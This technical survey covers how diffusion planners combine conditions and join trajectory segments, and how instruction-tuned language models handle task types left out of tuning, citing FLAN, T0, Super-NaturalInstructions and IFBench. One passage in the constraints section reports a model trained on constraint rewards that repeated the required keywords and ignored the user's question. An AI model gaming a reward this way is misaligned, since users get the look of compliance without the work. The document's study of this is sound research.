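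$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(x,y) - \epsilon(x,\varnothing)].$$

The term in brackets is the change that the condition makes to the prediction. With $w = 1$, the result is the ordinary prediction under $y$, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the influence of the condition. The method is called classifier-free because an older method needs a separate classifier to judge how well a noisy picture fits the condition.

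For several conditions, the program adds up the brackets:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x,\varnothing) + w\sum_i\,[\epsilon(x,y_i) - \epsilon(x,\varnothing)].$$

This follows from Bayes' rule if the conditions are independent given the trajectory. In other words, once we know the trajectory, learning that it satisfies one condition tells us nothing more about the others. Then

$$p(x \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \;\propto\; p(x)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x) \;\propto\; p(x)\prod_i \frac{p(x \mid y_i)}{p(x)}.$$

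Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient with respect to $x$ is the *score*, the direction in which a small change to the trajectory raises its probability fastest:

$$\nabla\log p(x \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) = \nabla\log p(x) + \sum_i\,[\nabla\log p(x \mid y_i) - \nabla\log p(x)].$$

At a given noise level, the ideal noise prediction is the score times a negative constant. The constant is negative because noise leads away from probable trajectories. Replacing each score with a noise prediction gives the rule with $w = 1$.

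The program excludes a condition by subtracting its bracket instead of adding it. Decision Diffuser therefore supports AND and NOT. It can't directly support OR because that would require the trajectory's probability under each condition, and the network predicts only the noise.

### A trajectory with one number

Suppose the trajectory is just the place where a robot stops in a corridor. Without a condition, the stopping places follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2. Under one condition they follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and under another, a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1.

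When we multiply or divide Gaussians, we add or subtract their *precisions*, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The combined precision is $1 + 1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$, so the variance is 2/3. The mean is the precision-weighted sum of the three means, divided by the combined precision:

$$\frac{1\times 1 + 1\times 2 - \tfrac12\times 0}{3/2} = 2.$$

The robot should stop around 2, farther from 0 than the midpoint of the two conditional means. Each condition alone shifts the average away from 0, and the two together shift it more.

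A diffusion planner, however, spends most of its steps on noisy trajectories. If we add noise of variance 1, every variance in the example rises by 1:

| Distribution | Without noise | With noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | Mean 0, variance 2 | Mean 0, variance 3 |
| First condition | Mean 1, variance 1 | Mean 1, variance 2 |
| Second condition | Mean 2, variance 1 | Mean 2, variance 2 |
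| Both, from the summed scores | Mean 2, precision 1.5 | Mean 2.25, precision 0.667 |
| Both, correct answer | Mean 2, precision 1.5 | Mean 2, precision 0.6 |

The last two rows agree without noise but differ with it, because conditions that are independent given the clean trajectory may not be independent given a noisy copy. If noise hides where the robot stopped, learning that it satisfied the first condition helps reveal where it stopped, and therefore whether it satisfied the second. In their main text, Ajay and colleagues state the assumption that the conditions are independent given the clean trajectory, but their derivation needs them to be independent given the noisy one.

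The error grows with the noise. Under very heavy noise, the summed scores imply a mean close to 3. They become correct as the noise disappears, but by then the earlier steps have influenced the result. In this example, a sampler that follows the summed scores in tiny steps from heavy noise down to none produces stopping places with mean 2.25 and variance 0.58 instead of 2 and 0.67.

One correction is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes many small random moves at each noise level before lowering the noise. With enough moves at the lowest levels, where the summed scores are almost right, earlier errors no longer affect the sample. MCMC adds computation, and an option that needs less is to generate several plans and discard the bad ones.

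Guidance stronger than $w = 1$ deliberately distorts the distribution of plans. With 1.8, the highest value that Ajay and colleagues used, even the noise-free target in this example would shift to a mean of 2.35 and a variance of 0.43. The resulting plans would be less varied but would match the conditions more strongly than typical recordings do.

The rule for NOT is cruder because it divides by the probability of the unwanted condition, when it should multiply by the probability that the condition is false. In the corridor, asking for the first condition but not the second gives a mean of −2, which is far from the places that satisfy either. Ajay and colleagues demonstrated NOT by asking for block $i$ above block $j$ and not $j$ above $i$. This is a weak test because the first condition already implies the second.

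### Blocks and gaits

In the main test of combined constraints, a simulated robot arm stacks four blocks. Ajay and colleagues trained on 10,000 demonstrations, each labelled with one constraint of the form "block $i$ is higher than block $j$". They then commanded either one such constraint or a group that put three of the blocks in order. In the stacking task the arm had to build a single tower, while the rearrangement task could require two. The success rates below have standard errors of about 3 percentage points:

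| Command | BCQ and CQL (offline RL) | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, stacking | 0% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| One constraint, rearrangement | 0% | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| Several constraints, stacking | Not reported | Not reported | 60.3% |
| Several constraints, rearrangement | Not reported | Not reported | 67.2% |

Decision Diffuser did as well with several constraints as with one, so it can't have ignored most of the command. If blocks are stacked in random order, only a third of the towers with block A above block B also have B above C. A planner that obeyed the first constraint in 58% of trials and left the second to chance would therefore satisfy both in only about 19%.

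It is less clear how new the behavior was. In the stacking task, the demonstrations built towers of four blocks, and a finished tower fixes the order of all six pairs of blocks. Many demonstrations must therefore have satisfied the combined command, although each was labeled for only one pair, so only the command was new. The rearrangement result is better evidence of new behavior, because some of those arrangements consisted of two towers.

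Ajay and colleagues tested skills on a simulated four-legged robot. They recorded 2,500 demonstrations each of bounding, pacing and trotting, and never mixed gaits within a demonstration. They also trained a classifier to name the gait from ten successive states. When they commanded bounding alone, the classifier detected it 98.2% of the time, and it detected pacing 97.7% of the time when they commanded pacing alone. When they commanded both, it assigned 60.1% of the time to one of them, 38.5% to the other and 1.4% to trotting. (The paper's text and table disagree about which of the two was more common.)

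The robot combined the gaits mostly by switching between them. In one run, it started out bounding and ended up pacing. No recording contained such a switch, so the robot was combining familiar gaits in a new way. However, the classifier had to pick one of three gaits, so it would have labeled even an awkward motion between two gaits as one of the three.

In a control experiment, Ajay and colleagues added the codes for two gaits and gave the network the sum as a single condition. The network failed to produce any gait because it had never received such an input. The composition rule instead calls the network once for each familiar command and adds the outputs. The network never has to process a new command, so the generalization comes largely from this addition.

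The arithmetic can't supply a skill that has no demonstrations. *SkillDiffuser* (2023) points out that Decision Diffuser works from a predefined library of skills. Ajay and colleagues say the demonstrations should show many ways to satisfy each condition, because a way of satisfying one condition may make it impossible to satisfy another. The combined plan's transitions between states must also resemble those in the demonstrations, or the network that selects actions may select the wrong ones.

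### Conflicting conditions

Ajay and colleagues report that Decision Diffuser produces incoherent behavior when given commands that can't be satisfied together, such as "A above B" and "B above A" in one tower.

The rule sums the brackets without measuring whether the conditions agree. In the corridor, suppose one condition puts the stopping place at −5 and another puts it at 5, both with variance 1. The calculation returns a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/3, the same variance as for the compatible conditions. The planner would stop the robot at a place that satisfies neither condition, and a separate check of the finished plan would have to detect the conflict.

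### New combinations in the surroundings

Duan and colleagues trained a diffusion planner to drive through a simulated roundabout where the other vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles, then tested it in traffic that included both. They conditioned the planner on the type of each vehicle, which describes the scene rather than the desired outcome.

In mixed traffic, the diffusion planner averaged 20 crashes, compared with 36 for a policy trained with PPO, a standard online RL method, and 37 for a plain imitation network. The imitation network was about the same size as the planner, so size does not explain the difference. The planner also did better than PPO even though it learned only from successful recorded runs, while PPO could explore. However, PPO could not have encountered mixed traffic by exploring the training environments.

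The results in the strategy game StarCraft were less clear. Duan and colleagues trained on teams made up of one type of unit and tested on mixed teams. With three units a side, having the diffusion planner control one unit, instead of an RL method controlling them all, raised the success rate from 42% to 49%. With five, the rate rose from 26% to at most 32%, which is within the margin of error. Using planners for more than one unit made the team worse, probably because each planner had learned to play alongside teammates controlled by the RL method.

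In the smaller game, success on mixed teams fell from 49% to 28% without information about unit types. Duan and colleagues also gave the planner one game state with different unit types and drew the futures it predicted. Short-range units moved together, while long-range units attacked from a distance. The planner had therefore learned how each type behaves, rather than continuing the most similar recorded game.

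Unlike Decision Diffuser, this network receives the new combination in one input. The input has a separate entry for each vehicle or unit, so an unfamiliar mixture is a new list of familiar entries, whereas summing the gait codes merged two commands into one unfamiliar code. Duan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a diffusion model gives some probability to unseen combinations. One assumption, which they acknowledge their trained networks may not satisfy, is that seen and unseen combinations lie on the same flat surface in the space of states.

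They also tested routes in a D4RL maze, where a diffusion model with no condition failed to produce valid paths between unseen pairs of start and end points. A second model, conditioned on three waypoints, accurately followed new combinations of waypoints. However, the user had to choose the waypoints, which is much of the problem of finding a route.

### Routes longer than any recording

Diffuser can join some routes on its own. In each denoising step, its network uses only nearby time steps to correct mismatches between neighboring parts of the plan. Over many steps, these corrections spread along the whole plan. Janner and colleagues trained it on straight-line runs, and it produced V-shaped routes by switching from one line to another where they crossed.

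Ajay and colleagues found something similar in an open area. They recorded 500 runs from A to B and 500 from B to C, and Decision Diffuser planned nearly straight routes from A through B to C. But the method mostly failed in the harder mazes that Ghugare and colleagues rebuilt to test stitching. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, measured its success at 0%, 30% and 0% in the small, medium and large point mazes. A test route there can be longer than any recorded run, so a model that generates the whole route at once has no examples of that length to imitate.

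Luo and colleagues' own planner, CompDiffuser, reached every goal in these three mazes. It divides a long plan into $K$ overlapping segments $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ and treats each one as depending only on its neighbors. For start $s$ and goal $g$,

$$p(\tau \mid s,g) \;\propto\; p(\tau_1 \mid s,\tau_2)\left[\prod_{k=2}^{K-1} p(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1})\right] p(\tau_K \mid \tau_{K-1}, g).$$

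A single network handles all the segments:

1. In training, it learns to denoise a short recorded segment. As clues, it receives separately noised copies of the segment's beginning and end, which stand in for the overlaps with its neighbors. Sometimes it receives a start or a goal instead.
2. After the command arrives, the program begins with $K$ segments of pure noise.
3. At each noise level, it denoises the segments in order. The first segment has to fit the start, the last has to fit the goal, and each has to fit the current versions of its neighbors.
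4. The program generates several complete plans, keeps the one whose segments agree best where they overlap, and blends the overlaps.
5. Another network turns the plan into actions. If the robot strays too far from the plan, the program makes a new one from the robot's current position.

For the household robot, one segment could resemble the recorded trip from the study to the kitchen, and the next could resemble the trip from the kitchen to the cellar. The two segments would overlap in the kitchen and have to match there. The planner needs no value estimates, because information about the cellar reaches the first segment through this overlap during denoising.

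### OGBench results and a refinement

In OGBench, a test route in the giant maze can be 30 blocks long, many times longer than any of the short recordings. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared several planners there in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* and introduced a refinement called RCD. Two useful older comparisons are HIQL, the two-level method that picks subgoals, and Generative Skill Chaining, which also joins diffusion segments but by averaging the noise predictions where neighboring segments overlap.

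| Method | Point, giant maze | Ant, large maze | Ant, giant maze | Humanoid, giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| HIQL | 0% | 67% | 2% | 3% |
| Generative Skill Chaining | 29% | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| CompDiffuser | 69% | 89% | 67% | 44% |
| RCD | 100% | 91% | 89% | 62% |

The diffusion planners do much better in the giant mazes, but the size of the gap depends on the test conditions. Luo and colleagues allowed more time in some mazes, and HIQL then reached 21% of the goals in the giant ant maze. They also measured 67% for CompDiffuser with the humanoid in the giant maze, but Lee and colleagues got 44% when they reran it. RCD's 62% is therefore higher than the rerun result but lower than the original.

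Part of the advantage comes from the designers' choice to have the diffusion planners plan only the agent's position on the map in all four mazes, while the network that selects actions controls the legs. When Luo and colleagues had CompDiffuser plan the ant's joint positions and speeds too, its success rate fell from 86% to 66% in the large maze and from 65% to 28% in the giant one. The 66% is about the same as HIQL's success rate in the large maze.

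RCD also loses much of its advantage when it works from camera images. Lee and colleagues measured 63% for RCD in the medium ant maze and 18% in the large one. Park and colleagues had reported 67% for plain cloning in the medium maze with images, so RCD's complicated procedure may not have helped there.

The method carries over to tasks that involve moving objects. When a simulated arm had to move four cubes, RCD succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 48% for CompDiffuser and 0% for plain cloning and HIQL. The diffusion planners' results depended partly on RL, because a policy trained with value estimates carried out their plans.

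### How an average of good segments becomes an impossible plan

Suppose a pillar stands in the kitchen, and half of the recorded runs pass it on the left and half on the right. One segment of a plan may pass it on the left and the next on the right. If the planner averages the two segments where they overlap, the robot's path goes through the pillar, although each segment was reasonable. Lee and colleagues call this *mode-averaging*, where a mode is one of the separate groups of likely plans.

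The risk increases with the number of segments. If nine segments each chose a side by a coin toss, they would all agree in only one of 256 plans on average. Real planners do better because neighboring segments influence each other during denoising, but in the giant ant maze, still only 15% to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided passing through walls, depending on the task.

Luo and colleagues describe a related failure in which several neighboring segments may cover little distance, leaving a long gap for the segment between them. No recorded segment goes that far, so the network generates one that crosses a wall. The same thing happens if the user sets $K$ too low. The first segment still begins at the start and the last still ends at the goal, but the middle of the plan is disconnected. When $K$ is too high, the plan goes back and forth to use up the extra time steps. CompDiffuser looks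 for a plausible plan of the specified length, which need not be the shortest route.

RCD tries to detect impossible plans while the planner is still denoising. It takes the current estimate of the finished plan, adds some noise and denoises it again. A plan that resembles the training segments should barely change, while a path through the pillar should shift left or right, because the training runs pass on one side or the other. RCD measures this change and the disagreement between neighboring segments where they overlap, then adjusts the plan to reduce both. It uses the existing network without further training.

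Lee and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the reconstruction error over all noise levels limits how improbable a plan can be under the model. RCD checks only one noise level at a time, so the proof supports the general approach but doesn't guarantee a good plan. The experiments are more persuasive, with the reconstruction check alone giving 79% success in the giant ant maze and the added overlap check raising this to 89%.

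Another remedy, CDGS, generates many candidate plans and removes bad ones along the way. It reached 83% in the same maze but took about 57 seconds per plan, compared with under 5 for RCD. In the large ant maze it succeeded in 63% of trials, a lower rate than CompDiffuser achieved without any search.

### Familiar segments, new routes

CompDiffuser reuses trajectories by design, since each part of its plan is supposed to resemble a recorded segment. But the command determines which segments the planner uses and how it joins them. A new goal changes the last segment directly and the earlier ones through their overlaps. Scene replay can't explain the results, because it would produce the same route from a given start for every goal.

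In OGBench's soccer task, the command specifies where the ball should end up. Some recordings show an ant walking without the ball and others show it dribbling, but none shows it walking to the ball and then dribbling it away. The planner therefore can't just retrieve a stored run, and has to begin with a walk that the command doesn't specify. In an open arena, CompDiffuser succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 24% for plain cloning and 15% for HIQL. It succeeded in only 17% in a maze, so this ability is still fragile.

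The planner can also recover from some mistakes by replanning, which a fixed sequence of recorded actions could not do. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, replanning when the ant strayed raised CompDiffuser's success rate in the giant maze from 29% to 67%.

As in the earlier maze tests, though, the walls never move. The planners learn where the walls are only from the paths of the recorded agents, so if someone shut the kitchen door, a new plan would probably still go through it. Diffuser might avoid this because its user can add a function at planning time that penalizes certain plans. A penalty on the doorway could shift the plan to recorded segments through the garden, but the user would have to know that the door was shut and add the penalty.

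## Do instruction-tuned language models perform kinds of task left out of their tuning?

Decision Diffuser can only combine constraints and skills that have codes in its training data. English is more flexible, because a sentence can describe a kind of task that the model has never practiced. Whether a language model can act on such a description depends on two stages of training: *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, and then instruction tuning. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, write the objective of the second stage as minimizing

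$$-\sum_i\sum_j \log p_\theta(t_{ij}\mid s_i,\, t_{i,<j}),$$

where $s_i$ is an instruction with its input and $t_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of the response. As in OCBC, this is imitation, and the objective has no term for a type of instruction that is missing from the tuning data. But a language model can also draw on its pretraining, which may have included that type of task.

### Leaving out a whole type of task

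In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) designed a test that later work often copied. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and answering questions from memory. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, most of which worded the instruction differently. They tuned a model on all the clusters but one and tested it on the one left out.

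One such cluster was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wei and colleagues tuned the model for this test on translation and many other tasks, but not on inference. They also left out paraphrase tasks, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to inference. They tuned a separate model for each held-out cluster and called all of these models FLAN.

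FLAN had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Without seeing any worked examples of the new task, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that did best on separate development data. A comparison with FLAN's own untuned version tells us more about what the tuning did. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where they measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

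| Held-out task | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, a few examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating French into English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 |
| Natural language inference (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 |

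In the first three rows, a few examples in the prompt helped the untuned model as much as tuning did. The model could already translate French and answer trivia questions, so tuning taught it to do so from an instruction alone. The science and inference results are better evidence of a new ability, since examples did not bring the untuned model up to FLAN's level. But the prompts also differed in those comparisons. FLAN's prompts listed the possible answers, while the untuned model received prompts written for GPT-3.

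Tuning helped little with tasks that already look like continuing a text, because an instruction adds little when the unfinished sentence shows the model what to do. FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven such tests, which covered common sense and pronoun reference.

### Clusters, size and wording

Wei and colleagues also held out three clusters at once and varied how many of the others they used for tuning. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose as they increased the number from one to seven, with no sign of leveling off, although the sentiment analysis cluster contributed almost nothing. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one also helped, but writing more templates for each dataset made hardly any difference.

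Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 tasks used in tuning may use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether tuning on many tasks would be enough without instructions. One model was tuned on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labeled with task and dataset names. When tested with ordinary instructions, these models averaged 37.3 and 46.6 across four held-out task clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Part of the difference may come from the unfamiliar format, because neither model had seen a full instruction during tuning. However, the second model scored only 47.0 when it was tested with task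 and dataset names, so the instructions seem to have carried useful information.

### Larger collections of tasks

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) left four types of task out of tuning, including natural language inference, and tested a single model on all four. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

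Two of Sanh and colleagues' results conflict with FLAN's. Tuning helped even a model with 3 billion parameters, and performance improved when each dataset came with more wordings of the instruction. Sanh and colleagues point out that their models were pretrained differently, by filling in missing words. Their wordings were also more varied. One prompt, for instance, was written from the viewpoint of an administrator of the website Quora who wanted to know whether to merge two questions. Sanh and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

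Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with a full written definition and usually worked examples. They held out 12 types (154 tasks) from training and, to avoid leaks, dropped any training task built from the same source as a test task. Performance on the held-out tasks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, up to 757 tasks. Using more than about 64 training examples per task brought no further improvement.

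Iyer and colleagues combined eight collections into 1,991 tasks and separated three levels of novelty:

1. The whole category of task is absent from tuning.
2. The task is new, but tuning included others in its category.
3. The task is familiar and only the examples are new.

Raising the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024 improved performance at the first two levels but did not change it at the third. A benchmark that tested only new examples of familiar tasks would not have shown the benefit. Adding categories tended to raise scores when the prompt contained no worked examples and lower them when it contained five.

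For their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, examples in the prompt again provided much of the benefit of tuning. On 14 standard tasks, tuning raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 68.2% when the prompt had no examples, but only from 69.9% to 70.3% when it had up to 32.

### How much of the gain comes from guessing in the right format?

A model's score on an unseen task can improve without the model learning to do the task. Suppose an instruction asks whether a review is "positive" or "negative". An untuned model might continue the review instead of answering, which counts as wrong. If tuning teaches the model only to pick one of the listed words, it will be right about half the time.

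Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured this effect on the held-out classification tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. They included a baseline that picks at random from the allowed answers. TK-Instruct is the model type that Wang and colleagues developed, here in a small version with 770 million parameters:

| Model | Answers on the allowed list | Correct answers |
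|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| TK-Instruct, one training example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guessing from the list | 100% | 42.6% |
| TK-Instruct, 200 training examples per task | Not reported | 52% |

With one example per training task, the model learned to answer in the right format and apparently little else. With 200 examples per task, it scored about nine percentage points above guessing, but most of its improvement over the untuned model still came from the format. Comparing the two models therefore greatly exaggerates how well the tuned model handles the task itself.

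Kung and Peng also changed the instructions. Their *simplified* definitions kept only the list of allowed answers for classification tasks and were empty for tasks that call for free text. Models trained and tested with these definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones. In another experiment, they kept the definitions but trained on *delusive* examples, which had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training examples per task, this also made almost no difference.

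These results are weaker evidence than they first appear, because neither experiment removed every source of information about the task. Models with simplified definitions still received two correct worked examples, and models with delusive examples still received the full definition. Wang and colleagues measured how well one source can replace the other. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on definitions together with two examples, then left out parts of the prompt in the test. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100:

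| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Definition and two examples | 54.3 |
| Two examples | 49.0 |
| Definition | 42.1 |
| Only a short label for the task | 12.4 |

Removing the definition lowered this model's score by only about 5 points, because the examples conveyed most of the same information. But when the model had no examples, the definition raised its score by about 30 points. We should therefore expect Kung and Peng's simplified definitions to lower scores only a little, even for a model that can use a full definition when it has to.

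Kung and Peng's further tests support the same conclusion. The delusive examples hurt performance when they appeared in the test, so the models did learn the task from examples. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions but not trained on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. Switching to simplified definitions lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, but lowered its classification score by only about 3 points. The experiments show how a success rate can mislead. They did not include models larger than 7 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much today's models depend on format.

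### When the style of the instruction is new

T0 did well in its designers' tests but scored only 32.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions. The untuned model it was built on scored 30.2, and a program that copied the answer from a worked example scored 28.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's instructions were too different in style from those T0 was trained on.

Kung and Peng's results support this explanation. T0 gave an allowed answer in only 65% of the classification trials and a correct one in 34%, which is worse than guessing. When they restricted it to the allowed answers, it was right in 51%. The small version of TK-Instruct, trained on ten examples per task, reached 47% under the same restriction. T0 had therefore learned something useful about these tasks that did not show in its unrestricted answers.

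The restriction also explains why the problem did not appear in T0's original tests. When a task had a fixed set of answers, Sanh and colleagues took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of letting it write freely. The model therefore couldn't fail by answering in the wrong form. Both methods are legitimate and measure whether the model favors the right answer, but Super-NaturalInstructions also measured whether it could produce the right kind of answer without being given the options.

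Iyer and colleagues observed a similar failure when they added a small amount of dialogue to their tuning data. Without examples in the prompt, scores on detecting stereotypes fell from 58.9 to 51.9 and scores on word analogies from 17.2 to 10.4. The model had got worse at producing the short, specially formatted answers that these tasks require, so the lower stereotype score does not mean that the dialogue had made it more biased.

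In the terms used for the robot arm, this is partly a failure of command retrieval. A familiar style of instruction prompts the model to answer in a familiar form, but an unfamiliar style may not. This doesn't fully describe T0, because the model still preferred the right answers more often than chance.

### Learning to apply rules that were never in training

All these models were pretrained on large collections of text, which may have included the held-out tasks. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on an artificial task. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model has to apply it to the first match in a longer string. For example, "replace *ab* with *q*" turns *cabdab* into *cqdab*. They tested the networks on rules that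 did not occur in training.

The networks started with random parameters and trained only on strings that the researchers generated, so no test rule could have leaked in from pretraining text, and the researchers could check the entire training set. Leaving a cluster of tasks out of instruction tuning doesn't give this assurance, because the model may have seen similar tasks in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of rules in it. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new rules, even with thousands of examples of each training rule. Networks trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule had only a handful of examples. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

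A plausible explanation is that a network can learn a few hundred rules separately, but having more rules makes it easier to learn the general operation of finding and replacing a string. The result agrees with the finding on Super-NaturalInstructions that more tasks help but more examples per task soon stop helping.

The correct output depends on the exact letters in the instruction, so the network could not produce it by guessing or by relying on a familiar format. This shows that a network trained by imitation can learn to use the content of a new instruction. But the result only partly answers Kung and Peng, because every rule specifies the same operation with different letters. A new rule is therefore much less novel than a first request for natural language inference.

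In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained networks only on rules with a regular structure, such as rules whose strings repeat every letter several times, and tested them on less regular ones. Networks trained on one type of structure failed completely, however many rules they had seen. Networks trained on a mixture of three types generalized to unrestricted strings, provided that there were more than 500 rules. The training rules therefore need to vary in the ways that the test rules will differ from them.

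The researchers also tuned Llama-2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on a harder task, which was to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters through the alphabet. When tuned on few different instructions, Llama-2 learned only to copy the sentence when there was nothing to replace. With more variety, it could carry out both steps with new words. Using a pretrained model removes the protection against leakage, but the result suggests that variety also helps larger networks.

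### Constraints that models have not practiced

Recent tests often give the model an ordinary task with one unusual requirement, such as writing a recipe in which no word occurs twice. A short program can check such a *constraint*, so nobody has to judge whether the answer resembles a reference. The constraint also makes the command more like a goal state, because the finished text either meets it or doesn't.

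For several years, the usual test of instruction following was IFEval, which has 25 types of constraint. Many models came to score above 80% on it, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types. They wrote 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to user requests that had never been public. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

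Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, meaning that the models learned the particular constraints in IFEval and not the general skill of following constraints. But they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so comparing the two benchmarks doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty. Even a model that was never trained on any constraint might do worse at producing a ratio of sentence types than at writing in lowercase letters.

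Their training experiments separate the two better. In one, a model was trained on the same constraints as in the test but with different numbers. For example, it might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the numbers used in the test. A model trained on a wider range that included the test numbers did as well as that second model or better. Only the numbers were new to the first model, so it had not fully learned what "at most" requires.

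When training omitted a whole category of constraint, performance on IFEval hardly changed if the category was letter case or format, but fell more if it was length or keywords. Other training may already have covered case and format well enough, since the starting model satisfied 83% of the case constraints and 94% of the format constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried to improve the general skill of following constraints with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model whenever the checking program accepted its answer. They trained on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appears in IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training on some constraints therefore improved performance on others, although the trained model still failed more than half of the IFBench tests.

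A separate comparison used the same prompts for reinforcement learning and for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. When both methods started from the same version of the model, reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, which tests new ones.

### Combinations, and neglecting the task

Combining constraints makes success less likely, even when each one is familiar. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints. The best model, with 72 billion parameters, satisfied every constraint in 26% of its answers. Of the fully correct answers from all the models, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five.

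A low rate of meeting all five constraints does not by itself show that a model has difficulty combining them. Separate errors accumulate, as they do when the robot arm picks up a carton and places it. A model that meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently, will meet all five only 33% of the time.

Training on combinations of constraints helped. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on both benchmarks than models trained on prompts with up to three, although no test prompt contained more than three.

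This training also taught a model to satisfy a prompt's constraints while neglecting its question, because the reward depended only on the constraints. One prompt asked for the price that would maximize a flower shop's profit, and required the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, several highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, instead of solving the problem.

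The problem extended beyond one answer. When GPT-4.1 judged how well responses dealt with the main request, it preferred those the model wrote before the training. Adding a second reward for general quality reduced the damage, but the model then scored only 30% on IFBench. High scores for following constraints are therefore incomplete evidence that a model does what the user asked.

Newer models do much better on the original test. By June 2026, Grok 4.3 led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, and two other models had reached 82.9%. The best current models can satisfy most of these unusual constraints, at least one or two at a time. But IFBench's constraints and checking programs had been public for almost a year by then, along with training data for related skills, so we can no longer infer from a score of 83% how a model would do on constraints its developers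 had never seen.

Other benchmarks now use much longer combinations. *LIFT* (2026) lists one with up to 20 constraints in a prompt and another with up to 40 criteria. A model that met each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 40 in only 45% of its answers. *LIFT* also describes two studies in which models trained on experts' lists of criteria improved on held-out instruction-following benchmarks, so the transfer is not limited to constraints that a program can check.

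### Why it is hard to hold a task out

In the studies of FLAN, T0 and their successors, an unseen task is one that was left out of instruction tuning. It may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

The most obvious concern is that the pretraining text contains the test questions with their answers. Wei and colleagues looked for test examples that shared a run of about 13 words with FLAN's pretraining text. They compared FLAN's scores on all the examples with its scores on those without overlap, and found no general tendency for the overlapping examples to raise the scores.

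The results of such a search are hard to interpret. In DROP, a reading comprehension test, the search found overlap in all but 61 of 9,536 examples. In nearly all the overlapping examples, the shared words came from the passage to be read, and in no case did both the question and its answer appear, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The search can also miss a real leak, because a translated or reworded question may share no long run of words with the original.

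A second possibility is that the pretraining text contains other examples of the same kind of task. Sanh and colleagues point to websites that list trivia questions with their answers, the same data one would use to train a model to answer them. They suspect that such material plays a large role in how untuned models handle new tasks. A search for copied test questions would not find these examples. The FLAN results on trivia and translation fit this suspicion, since the model needed only a few examples to do both before any tuning.

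The boundaries between kinds of task are also unclear. Wei and colleagues considered paraphrase too similar to inference to keep in training when testing on inference, whereas T0's training included it. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping is imperfect. Defining kinds more broadly makes the test stricter, but almost any two language tasks have something in common.

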